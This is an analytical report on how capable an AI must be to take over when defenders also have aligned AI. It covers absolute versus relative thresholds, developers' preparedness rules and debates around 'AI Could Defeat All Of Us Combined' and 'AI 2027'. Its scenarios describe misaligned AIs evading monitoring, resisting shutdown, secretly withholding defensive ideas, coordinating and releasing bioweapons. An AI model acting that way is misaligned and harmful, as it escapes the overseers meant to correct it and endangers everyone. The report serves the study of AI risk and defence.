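# Absolute and relative capability requirements for AI takeover when defenders also use advanced AI

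## Two ways to state how capable an AI must be to take over

An AI takeover is an event in which one or more AIs gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Most work on the subject concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. How capable such a system would have to be depends on whom it would have to beat. Governments, companies and armies would quite possibly be harder to beat if they defended themselves with aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its developers and users intend, than if they had no advanced AI. People who disagree about how close the danger is sometimes have different opponents in mind.

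Suppose an AI could break into most of today's company networks. Before it tries, the companies use an equally good AI to search those networks for flaws, and their engineers fix what it finds. The attacker is as skilled as before, but most of the ways in are gone. It looks formidable against the unrepaired networks but may look rather ordinary against the repaired ones. Break-ins alone would not amount to a takeover, so this example can't settle whether the AI has reached the level at which a takeover becomes possible. It does show, on a small scale, why that is hard to judge.

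Part of this case is already real. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks (cyber ranges). According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models solved the institute's most difficult range in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The network had stronger security controls than the one AISI had used in April, and its builders had not planted a route in. But the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and no active defender guarded the network. AISI had earlier written that its ranges, unlike well-defended real networks, lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The result is therefore evidence about the attacker's skill, but almost none about what happens when an equally capable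 AI is defending.

### What counts as a takeover

Sources on AI takeover describe slightly different outcomes. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a literal defeat, in which people could "all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider term "loss of control", in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An AI that copied itself across the world's servers and resisted every attempt at removal, but otherwise left people alone, would fit that description without having taken over. The report sets aside a passive kind of loss, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. That is not a takeover as meant here either, because no AI gains control against anyone's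 wishes.

The *takeover threshold* is the lowest capability at which an AI that tried to take over would be likely to succeed. "Likely" does not specify an exact probability. Someone who regards a one-in-twenty chance of success as intolerable will want to act well before an AI reaches the threshold. Bengio and colleagues note that it is hard to say when a model would be likely enough to undermine control that governments should require safeguards.

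It also matters who the attacker is. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, starts from the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if one tried, and distinguishes four ways in which AIs might have it:

- A single AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other.
- A set of agents could take over by coordinating, and is in fact able to coordinate.
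- A set of agents would disempower humanity if they all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- The same would happen if they all sought power over a long period, again without coordinating.

A threshold fits the single agent and the coordinating group best, because one can ask what the attacker as a whole can do. It fits the uncoordinated cases less well, because the attackers might be fighting each other and the outcome depends on how many act at about the same time and how quickly people can correct each one.

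### The notation, with small numbers

Four symbols will serve for everything that follows. *A* is the attacker's capability. θ0 is the takeover threshold against people who have no advanced AI. *D* is the capability of the defenders together with the AI they use, and θ(*D*) is the threshold against those defenders. The two ways of stating the requirement are then:

- **Absolute requirement:** *A* ≥ θ0. The attacker has to reach a level fixed against an unchanging baseline.
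- **Relative requirement:** *A* ≥ θ(*D*). The attacker has to reach a level that depends on what the defenders have at the time.

The threshold θ(*D*) rises with *D* and equals θ0 when the defenders have no advanced AI. Both *A* and *D* change over time, which makes the relative version hard for forecasters to use.

As an invented example, suppose people without advanced AI have a capability of 20, and an attacker must exceed the defenders by 30 points because the defenders start out with the land, the factories and the armies. Then θ(*D*) = *D* + 30, and θ0 is 50. Suppose also that the attacker has *A* = 60.

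| Situation | *D* | θ(*D*) | Is *A* ≥ θ0? | Is *A* ≥ θ(*D*)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has defensive AI | 20 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Defenders use good defensive AI | 50 | 80 | Yes | No |
| Good defensive AI exists, but nobody has deployed it | 20 | 50 | Yes | Yes |

The same attacker passes the absolute test in every row and fails the relative test only where the defence is running. Defensive AI demonstrated in a laboratory does not raise *D* until somebody installs it. Partial deployment is harder to score because its effect depends on how many networks the attacker needs. If half of all companies had repaired their networks, an attacker that needed only a few could target the other half, and the threshold would hardly rise. An attacker that needed nearly all of them would face a threshold close to the full 80.

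How steeply θ rises with *D* is separate from how large *D* is. Suppose the rule were θ(*D*) = 46 + *D*/5. The threshold against people without advanced AI (*D* = 20) would still be 50, but raising *D* to 50 would now lift it only to 56, so the attacker at 60 would pass both tests despite a well-equipped defence. Much of the disagreement about defensive AI is about which of these two rules is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured the slope for anything as large as a takeover.

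Under either rule, an AI below θ0 is also below θ(*D*), so reaching the absolute threshold is necessary for a takeover but may not be enough. This holds only if the defenders' AI does them no harm. Carlsmith notes that people may need powerful AI agents to hold another powerful agent in check, and that all of these agents together might be able to take over if they coordinated. In the table's terms, if the defensive AI changed sides, the defenders would lose up to 30 points and the attacker would add something to its 60. *D* should therefore include only trusted systems, meaning those that defenders have good reason to believe are not working against them.

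A single number for capability is a simplification. Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that bear on loss of control, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and autonomous replication, and they report that experts disagree about which combination or level is required. A system might be very good at intrusion but poor at persuasion. Several of the seven abilities also depend on the strength of an opponent. To evade oversight, an AI has to get past a particular overseer. To replicate on rented computers, it has to pass the cloud companies' identity checks. The models covered by Bengio and colleagues failed at this step, and the companies could make the checks harder.

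### Relative thresholds in use

AI companies already use relative wording in their own rules, often without stating what *D* is. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability. A model qualifies if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was then unreleased. This threshold concerns cyberattacks, not takeover, but it has the same structure as θ(*D*), because an unchanged model could drop back below "Critical" if the owners of critical systems hardened them further.

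Another relative measure uses shares instead of levels. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, divides all AI labour into cooperative and uncooperative pools and tracks how the two grow. It counts a future as high-risk once the uncooperative share passes 10%, a threshold the modellers admit is somewhat arbitrary. If both pools grew at the same rate, every AI could become far more capable without the risk rising on this measure, though an absolute measure would show it rising.

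The fixed baseline also needs care, because defenders already use AI today. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work. A test against the company networks of late 2026 therefore already includes a little of *D*, so the definition of a fixed θ0 must include either a date or an explicit assumption that defenders have no advanced AI.

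The same episode shows why *D* has to refer to the AI that defenders have, not the best AI that exists. The offer came days after OpenAI said it was delaying Astra, so for a time the company kept the stronger model while outside defenders received a version of the weaker one, Sol, which never completed AISI's hardest range. Sol could still help with defence, since finding and fixing individual flaws may well be easier than chaining them into a complete intrusion. But outside defenders would have had a weaker model than an attacker at Astra's level.

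Sometimes a defensive tool does not exist, even though the technology to build it might. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, raised this in a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one beforehand. One missing product is weak evidence about defence in general, but it is a reason not to fill in *D* with whatever defenders could in principle have.

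### Capability, resilience and motive

Arguments about takeover often conflate what the AI can do, what the world can withstand, and whether the AI would try to take over. The notation uses *A* for the AI's capability and θ(*D*) for the world's resilience. It has no symbol for motive because the threshold is defined for an AI that does try.

Each of the three needs its own evidence. When AISI's testers have a model attack a simulated network, they learn about its capability. They don't learn whether it would attack anything unprompted, and learn only a little about how well real companies would withstand an attack. A long record of good behaviour is some evidence about a system's motive, but not about whether the world could stop the system if it behaved differently. Karnofsky deliberately sets motive aside by assuming that AIs have for some reason combined to overthrow humanity, and asks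 only whether they would win.

Carlsmith says the separation matters in practice because once an AI is able to take over, human survival depends on how it chooses among its options, whereas before it depended on which options the AI had. If the world stays resilient enough, people never have to rely on the AI's motives. He thinks people should aim for this at least with respect to any single agent, by keeping the rest of the world powerful enough relative to it.

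Bengio and colleagues divide the subject a little differently, into capabilities, the propensity to use them harmfully, and the deployment environment. The environment includes how critical the systems around the AI are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities that the same model lacks when it answers customers' questions in a chat window. This report counts such permissions as part of resilience, because granting them lowers the threshold without changing *A*.

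The three questions are separate, but their answers affect one another. An AI that thinks its chances are poor has a reason to hold back, so a higher threshold may also discourage attempts, though it will not prevent all of them. The 2025 essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why an AI well short of the threshold might still act. It might expect its developers to shut it down or delete it, and prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It might overestimate its own strength, or want less than control of the whole world. Such attempts could do great damage without being takeovers. An AI far above the threshold might also never try, in which case humanity would be safe only because of the AI's motives.

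### Three positions

One position keeps the fixed baseline. Karnofsky argues that AIs of merely human ability could defeat everyone if there were enough of them, and that spreading AI among many owners would not help if the AIs sided with one another. A second position holds that defensive AI raises the capability needed for takeover. Buterin (2025) takes this view in *My response to AI 2027*, which criticises a well-known scenario of AI catastrophe for letting the leading AI gain enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. A third position doubts that defensive AI raises the requirement by much. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects even powerful, well-meaning AI to fail as a defender in many scenarios, because attackers have the advantage, people do not trust the AI enough to let it act, and its resources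 are limited.

These positions differ more on facts than on definitions. Much depends on the attacker's lead, meaning how far the most capable misaligned AI is ahead of the best trusted system. A small lead matters less if θ rises steeply with *D*, and the steepness depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same AI. It also matters how long a working defence takes to reach the hospitals, power companies and ministries that need it. Widespread AI may give an attacker new things to seize, which could lower the threshold, perhaps even below θ0. Defenders have had to adopt their attackers' technology before, with mixed success.

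## The case for measuring against a fixed baseline

A relative requirement depends on an estimate of which AI the defenders trust, where it is running and how much it helps. That estimate would be hard to make and soon out of date. An absolute requirement needs only a description of the baseline. Testers can compare a model from 2024 and a model from 2026 against the same description and see how much closer the newer one comes to meeting the requirement. If the baseline changed too, they couldn't tell from a higher score alone whether the attacker had improved or the defence had been neglected.

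A baseline that changes with each new model can also hide a slow rise in danger. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it raises a novice's chance of making a known pathogen by at least 10 percentage points. In this invented example, the chance is 2% with the tools of 2021, and four yearly models raise it to 8%, 14%, 20% and 26%. Each model adds only 6 points, so a developer who compares every model with the last one never treats any of them as dangerous. Yet the second model is already 12 points above the 2021 baseline, which exceeds the threshold.

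Caution is another reason to use a fixed baseline. People who overestimate their defences may allow an AI past the real takeover threshold, and a takeover is by definition lasting, whereas underestimating defences loses time and money. In the earlier example, where the threshold was 50 without defensive AI and 80 with it, a rule that stops development at 80 is safe only if the defensive AI is actually running, while a rule that stops it at 50 doesn't depend on anyone having installed it.

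### The baselines in developers' rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs safeguards, uses several fixed baselines. OpenAI closely tracks a type of risk only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with existing tools and without frontier AI. The framework gives 2021 as an example of the cutoff for "existing" tools. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. ChatGPT came out the following year, so the comparison is roughly with search engines and textbooks.

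OpenAI still uses this comparison, in almost the same wording, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet Californian and European law.

OpenAI uses a different baseline, 2024, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model is "High" if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a whole generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The cyberattack thresholds have no baseline year. A model can reach "High" by automating attacks from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets", so this threshold is relative, as is the "Critical" one for cyberattacks. OpenAI's rules therefore contain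 both absolute and relative requirements.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the announcement that came with these rules, also summarises the two levels by comparison with what came before. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented ones. Whether a route counts as unprecedented depends on which earlier period it is compared with.

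The thresholds closest to takeover are the loss-of-control tiers in the governance framework. OpenAI places a model in Tier 2 if it is broadly equal to an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. One Tier 3 example is an AI that gains resources "against active countermeasures". The human expert is a fairly fixed baseline, but monitoring and countermeasures can change. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

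Anthropic has also mixed the two kinds. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes two thresholds that Anthropic had attached to the fourth of its AI safety levels. The institute is a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction. The first threshold was an AI that could clearly replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely. The second was AI models becoming the main source of national security risk in a major area. How long an AI can avoid shutdown depends on who is trying to shut it down. The second threshold depends on how the risk from AI compares with other dangers, so a government could bring it closer just by reducing one of those dangers.

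OpenAI's preparedness rules count the death or grave injury of thousands of people as severe harm, and the governance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. Neither is a threshold for takeover. A fixed baseline for takeover needs an argument that an AI with a specified level of ability could defeat everyone.

### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

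Karnofsky makes such an argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. In older arguments, the AI had abilities far beyond any human's, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "cognitive superpowers". It might design ever better AI, break into computers everywhere, or invent cheap weapons that no army could withstand. Karnofsky thinks many readers will find those arguments convincing, but he wants to show that the danger doesn't depend on such abilities.

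1. A company trains an AI that can do whatever a person could do while working remotely from a computer. For the sake of the example he puts this around 2036. A later date would only make the numbers larger.
2. Training such a system costs far more than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
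3. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces.
4. The copies earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power. There could soon be billions of them.
5. They obtain property and servers that people can't shut down.
6. From there they build enough weapons, or get into enough of the world's computer systems, to overpower everyone else.

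The argument depends heavily on the fifth step, because people could otherwise switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs. He suggests that human allies, perhaps recruited through threats, deception or honest promises of better treatment later, could rent buildings and computers in their own names. AIs might also exploit flaws in a company's security to use its servers as a headquarters while appearing to do its work. If they already operated many drones, they could defend some territory. Once a headquarters had enough destructive power, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now.

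He expects the AIs to behave well for most of this time. A population close to revolt mostly avoids isolated, hopeless attacks and moves quickly when it sees a real chance, so there might be warning signs but little time to act on them.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* criticises the fourth step, questioning whether desk and online work would be enough for hundreds of millions of capable workers. New medicines and product designs have no economic value until somebody turns them into products. This is a fair reason to doubt that growth would be so fast, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would happen at all, since trading in financial markets, one of Karnofsky's examples, needs no factory. Weapons need factories, or at least workshops, so the objection may be stronger against the last step.

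By default, Karnofsky expects AIs throughout the economy, and he supposes that most of the AIs that people try to use for help are working with the attackers. He mentions this both when he explains how the AIs would escape shutdown and when he explains how they would win. He writes "especially if", so he doesn't treat this assumption as strictly necessary, but the argument is much weaker without it. Computers that can run 300 million misaligned copies can also run 300 million trusted ones. If each side had that many, one could no longer predict the winner by counting AIs against humans. One would have to count misaligned AIs against humans and their trusted AIs together, which is a relative requirement.

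The argument fits best where all the AIs are copies of one system, or where developers trained them so similarly that they are likely to share flaws. Karnofsky also considers a world with few AIs, and thinks it would in many ways be more dangerous, because a single AI could copy itself with little competition for resources like server space. This somewhat weakens the case for a fixed baseline, because it means other AIs can hinder an attacker even when nobody has deployed them as a defence.

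### Takeover-capable AI

Another approach defines an AI as *takeover-capable* if it would have more than a 25% chance of taking over in a world where no other actor had access to powerful AI. In this report's notation, that threshold is θ0 with "likely" set at 25%. This definition lets forecasters assess one system without guessing what everyone else will have built by then.

The condition about other actors may largely determine which systems meet the definition. If an AI company, or a state hostile to the United States, could be certain that nobody else would ever have powerful AI, it would have a huge advantage over the rest of the world as soon as it developed something stronger than it has now. If it wanted to take over, a forecast of more than 25% might well be right. The definition also allows for indirect routes, in which the AI escapes and builds a more powerful successor, or helps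 its developers or a hostile state to seize power. On that reading, existing systems might already qualify, because of the imagined monopoly rather than their capabilities.

For example, suppose the threshold θ0 is 50 and a model has a capability of 30, so it fails today. If the definition means that every rival is removed permanently, and the model's owner can improve it by 10 points a year, it passes in two years. Whether the model is "takeover-capable" then depends on how long the rivals are gone, which the definition doesn't specify.

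One of several ways to fix this is to require that the AI itself end up holding the power, even if people help it. That would exclude a model that serves only as a tool in a human coup, but an escaped AI with unlimited time and no rivals could still develop until it qualified.

One could instead ask how much the theft of a model would raise the risk of an AI-assisted takeover. This means comparing a future in which the leading developers keep all their later models secure with one in which thieves take the current models first and security becomes just as good afterwards. The model would count as dangerous if the theft at least doubled the chance of takeover. For an AI that seeks power on its own, the similar question is how much the risk rises if developers take six months longer to learn which models they should not deploy. Both questions take into account whatever defences the real world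 has, but they are harder to answer than the question they replace because each requires forecasting two entire futures.

Another version counts an AI as takeover-capable once no plausible intervention on human-controlled institutions within a few months could prevent a plausible takeover. An AI running unnoticed inside its developer's systems would not qualify if better security, imposed from outside, could still defeat it. Delaying a takeover has to count as preventing it, because otherwise it is hard to say what could stop a country as large as China, which might in the long run make its own chips and put its data centres underground.

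The theft test and the test of timely action both depend on what real institutions can do, so they are relative requirements. The original definition could perhaps stay absolute if it fixed the model, its computing power and a one-year period as well as the opponents. That would be less elegant, but it would give testers something definite to examine.

### Out-thinking humanity

A bolder view is that a fixed baseline works even when defenders have loyal AI. MIRI defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones", which compares it with humans alone rather than with humans aided by other AIs. One defense of that choice is that weaker AIs are a resource for whoever directs them. They strengthen humanity as long as it is the best strategist around. Once a superintelligence becomes the better strategist,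 they become resources for it instead, and it might well switch them off and run something better on the same computers. If that is right, defensive AI hardly raises the threshold for takeover, however good it is by today's standards.

MIRI also expects AI to pass through the human range quickly. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. Modern transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. If general ability grew as abruptly as ability in Go did, a defence that raised the threshold from 50 to 80 might delay a takeover by only weeks. But the Go example doesn't show how fast programs surpass one another, and a program that no human can beat may still lose to the next program.

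On the opposite view, superintelligence has always implicitly meant a gap between a new AI and the best existing one. In the classic stories of doom, the new AI wins because nothing else is nearly as capable. Developers can avoid such a gap by moving in small steps, testing at regular checkpoints and deploying continuously, so that the newest model is never much smarter than the last. The most capable trusted AIs would supervise each new model and would at first have more computing power than it. An AI only slightly smarter than the many suspicious AIs around it would probably fail to take over.

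Those who hold the bolder view reply that a series of small steps can still end with an AI that could defeat everyone, even if each step looks safe and reversible. Supporters of small steps can answer that people don't have to take the next step until a checker they trust has examined the current one. This is a good answer if the checks work, but a flaw that slipped through once would then be in the supervisors of every later model. Developers would also have to hold back even when a rival did not. How large a lead an attacker would need is a separate question, but on the bolder view, a lead over other AIs is the wrong thing to measure.

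The underlying disagreement is about whether a more capable AI could take control of weaker ones, which a definition can't settle. If it could easily hijack, persuade or outwit the AIs that guard a power grid, then comparing it with unaided humans is about right. If those AIs would stay loyal to the people who run the grid, the comparison should count them as part of the defence.

### Where a fixed baseline misleads

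A fixed baseline exaggerates the danger when a defence works. If every company that makes DNA to order began to screen its customers properly, a model's help would lead to fewer weapons, but its rating under the 2021 comparison would stay the same. Similarly, if a dozen freely available models already gave novices the same help, a new model would still reach "High", though withholding it would prevent rather little. This may be acceptable in a rule about safeguards, where a false alarm is less serious than a miss, but it is a poor way to forecast harm.

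The fixed threshold θ0 may also be a poor guide to when an AI would attack. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that an AI acts only when it sees a realistic chance of success. Such an AI might wait long after passing θ0, or attack before reaching it if it expected other AIs to join in.

A fixed baseline also becomes harder to measure in practice every year. To compare a model with the tools of 2021, testers need people who work without AI, but volunteers who give up chatbots for a test still keep whatever they have already learned from them.

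The errors in the other direction are more worrying. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers compare a model with individual experts, and the top tier, Tier 3, is for models that surpass the best of them. But Karnofsky argues that AIs of ordinary human ability would be enough if there were hundreds of millions of them. A model in Tier 2, about as good as one expert and able to evade monitoring, comes close to what he describes. If he is right, a developer who waited for Tier 3 before worrying about takeover would start too late. A threshold for a single model would have to account for how many copies are running and whether they can coordinate.

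The baseline is also becoming outdated. In 2021 people ran most power stations, companies and weapons without much help from AI. Karnofsky expects AIs to take part in high-level company decisions and perhaps to operate cars, robots and military drones. An attacker that could take control of those systems might need less capability than one that faced the people of 2021. This undermines the argument from caution. If AI in the economy lowered the real threshold from 50 to 40, an AI at 45 would pass a test fixed at 50 but could still win. Anyone who relies on a fixed threshold therefore also has to track how much of the world AIs are running.

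## The case that defensive AI raises the bar

AI in power stations and ministries gives an attacker more to seize, but people can also use AI to guard those places. The fullest argument that this defense would matter is a reply to *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several colleagues published it in April 2025. They treated 2027 as the most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the story's worse ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps racing its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, because it wrongly thinks it has solved the alignment problem. An AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading bioweapons in major cities, waits until nearly everyone carries them, and sets them off with a chemical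 spray, after which drones kill the survivors.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, objects to the last steps of the scenario because he thinks they give new powers to the AI but not to humans. He doesn't dispute the dates, or that superintelligent AI would be dangerous by default. In the scenario, there are cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and even mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Nanobots and swarms of solar collectors around the sun are emerging technologies by 2030. Yet people in 2030 die of an infection much as they would have in 2025.

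Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a copy of the essay on LessWrong, that he sees no contradiction. The published story leaves the point open, but he imagines that the leading companies and their AIs spend 2028 buying up, partnering with or crushing their competitors. In his version, the new medicine exists, but almost all of its developers are AIs from OpenBrain or DeepCent, or derivatives of them, and all of them are working towards misaligned goals.

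That makes the story consistent. In this report's notation, *D* counts only trusted systems, so a world full of very advanced technology can still have a low *D* if untrustworthy AIs make all of it. But the explanation also makes the takeover depend more on the mergers and less on the bioweapon, and governments could block mergers well before anyone has built a superintelligence. Buterin's criticism is therefore partly right, because the ending needs an extra step in which independent defenders disappear, and the likelihood of that step is debatable.

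### Engineered disease

Buterin begins with defences that people are already developing. Better ventilation, air filters and germicidal ultraviolet light (UVC) reduce the spread of airborne disease without anyone having to do anything. Passive tests could tell people within hours that they are infected. Other sensors could look for unknown viral sequences, which ordinary PCR tests can't do because they amplify only known ones. He also expects ways to strengthen the immune system that work better and more generally than the Covid vaccines and could be made in local factories.

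He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a simple boost to the immune defences of the airways by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, within the 10 to 20 he suggests. A disease stops spreading when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Measles, among the most contagious diseases known, usually causes an estimated 12 to 18 infections per case in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would roughly stop it, but a 10-fold cut would not.

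The combined reduction depends on coverage. Suppose half of all transmission happens in buildings that never get the filters and lamps. The air measures then remove three-quarters of only the other half, which leaves 62.5% of the original transmission. That is a reduction by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The combined factor falls from 18 to about 7, and a disease as contagious as measles would still spread. Buterin acknowledges that governments in 2025 were slow and still kept many of their records on paper, but he replies that the scenario describes a different world. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install some lamps and filters.

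Early detection may matter more than the transmission figure against the attack in the scenario, because that attack works only if nobody notices the infection while it spreads. Buterin thinks widespread sequencing would also catch several agents that become dangerous only in combination. He also suggests more speculative protections, such as microscopic filters inside the nose and lungs, or a wearable device that prints and injects the right treatment. He admits that none of this protects against mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules).

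One commenter, Viliam, objected that a clever attacker would weaken defences before attacking. It could make precautions look foolish, design a filter that stops every virus except its own, keep a list of the people who use other filters, and send drones after them. This is a good objection to relying on any single defence, but it is weaker against several defences made by different people, because the attacker must then corrupt or bypass each one without alerting the rest.

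Buterin expects such a war to be extremely dangerous under almost any precautions, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already has a comfortable position in the world. Deterrence can work with much less effective filters, though it works less well against an AI that expects its developers to shut it down anyway.

### Hacking and persuasion

Buterin disagrees with the many security professionals who think defenders can do no better than patch flaws quickly and deter attackers by stockpiling flaws of their own. He says he is more optimistic than most experts. He accepts that, in the short term, a superintelligent bug-finder available only to the attacker would find a great many bugs. But if good bug-finders were openly available, software developers would run them on every new version before releasing it. They could also use formal verification, which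 proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. The attacker would then face something like the repaired networks in the opening example.

As evidence, he cites a fall in the number of bugs per thousand lines of code where programmers use the best security techniques. The figures come from a survey that he had an AI research tool compile, and they are better evidence that bug rates are falling than of how far they will fall. He expects some bugs to survive because human intentions are complicated, so a program can meet its specification and still not do what people wanted. Companies will also prefer adding features to removing flaws in products where a flaw does little harm. He thinks neither reason applies to the control software of a system that keeps people alive. Hardware would need similar treatment, with factories designed so that others can check what the chips contain.

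Buterin also points out that the scenario imagines 100 million wildly superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't write code without such flaws, he says, superintelligence would be far less powerful than the scenario assumes. His argument is persuasive about what is technically possible, but a hospital attacked by a superintelligence would still be vulnerable if it had no access to another one to secure its code.

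An AI could defeat all of these measures by convincing enough people that they didn't need them, or that anyone preparing a defence was a criminal. Buterin hopes for a less uniform media environment, so that one campaign can't reach everybody in the same form. He also wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them, so that a person facing a superintelligent persuader would have help from an analyser only slightly less capable. An early example of such a tool is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that checks web links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours.

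He concedes that not everyone would have such a tool in time. But if the important decisions all fall within one election cycle, as in the scenario, it may be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make them. In his experience, many such people already consult several AIs.

Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin up to this point, but doesn't see who would supply the analyser. In the scenario, no company has an AI that is both nearly as capable as OpenBrain's and trustworthy. DeepCent might have a capable one, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't and shouldn't trust a Chinese-made adviser. Eli Lifland, who also worked on the scenario, adds that being able to check whether an AI is aligned may matter more than being able to build an aligned one. The misaligned AIs would have to stop people from discovering a good test. He thinks a superintelligence could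 probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than humans. If so, defensive AI would help most in the early part of the danger window.

### What the defences depend on

Buterin names three conditions for protecting more than a small community of enthusiasts:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control all of them.
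2. Consensus-1 can't hack and disable every other country's or city's defences at once.
3. Consensus-1 doesn't control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He tries to show, with his arguments about software and persuasion, that pessimists give up on the second and third too early. He regards the first as a choice. Governments might all depend on one supplier, such as the American data company Palantir, or combine local and open-source technology.

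All three have to hold at once. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all three would hold only about half the time. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* similarly argues that victory in any one sufficient domain could break the entire defence. Redundancy would improve the odds. If several cities can each produce filters and run their own networks, the attacker has to succeed against all of them, so the number of separate security zones may matter as much as the strength of any one.

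Kokotajlo accepts that such preparations could prevent a clean, instant victory. He suspects that real events would be messier than his story, which he and his colleagues kept short and simple. But he distinguishes surviving a strike from winning the war that follows. Even if France's power grid and networks resisted every superintelligent hacker, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies, both in the middle of an industrial explosion.

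Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who joined the discussion, reads Buterin's first condition as an answer to this, namely that there might be no single army under Consensus-1's control, even in the United States. He doubts that local police forces could resist a national military. But a government might buy its military AI from several companies, so that different units ran on different systems. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could do this but expects that it wouldn't, because it would slow the country down against China, officials would already have decided that OpenBrain's AI was safe, and the AI would be superb at lobbying. Finnveden also worries that AIs with different histories might all be misaligned and cooperate with each other.

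The exchange about France exposes a gap in Buterin's case. Air filters, lamps and verified code protect against sudden attacks, but he says much less about an opponent that already owns most of the world's factories. Defensive AI would have to raise the threshold before that point, by keeping any one AI from acquiring that industrial base. After that, resilient infrastructure would mostly just delay a takeover.

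### Who would build the defences

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raises a more basic difficulty. In *AI 2027*, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so the defensive technologies would have to come from those same AIs. If a sensor network would prevent the takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor one. Demski thinks Buterin's picture requires a world with many more independent AIs than the scenario describes. Even hundreds of leading companies might not be enough, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. He also doubts that examining one attack at a time proves much, since a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can think of.

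Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, asks whether an AI could withhold its ideas without being detected. He imagines that OpenBrain's employees want defensive technology because they don't want to die. They ask an early model, Agent-1, for the 50 most promising approaches and separately ask human experts for 50. If the experts propose an excellent idea that the model left out, the omission is some evidence that the model is withholding ideas. The company could then train the model against such omissions and hope that the training generalizes to other work.

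Kokotajlo doubts that anyone would act on the evidence. He compares a misaligned AI to OpenAI in 2025. Many people didn't want the company to gather unaccountable power, and outside experts could have listed ten reforms to prevent it. OpenAI was quite possibly carrying out none of them, and there was no general outcry. People could not agree on whether the company had bad intent or was acting reasonably, if a little differently from how they would have liked. The AI could likewise run several showy defence projects and neglect the ones that would stop it.

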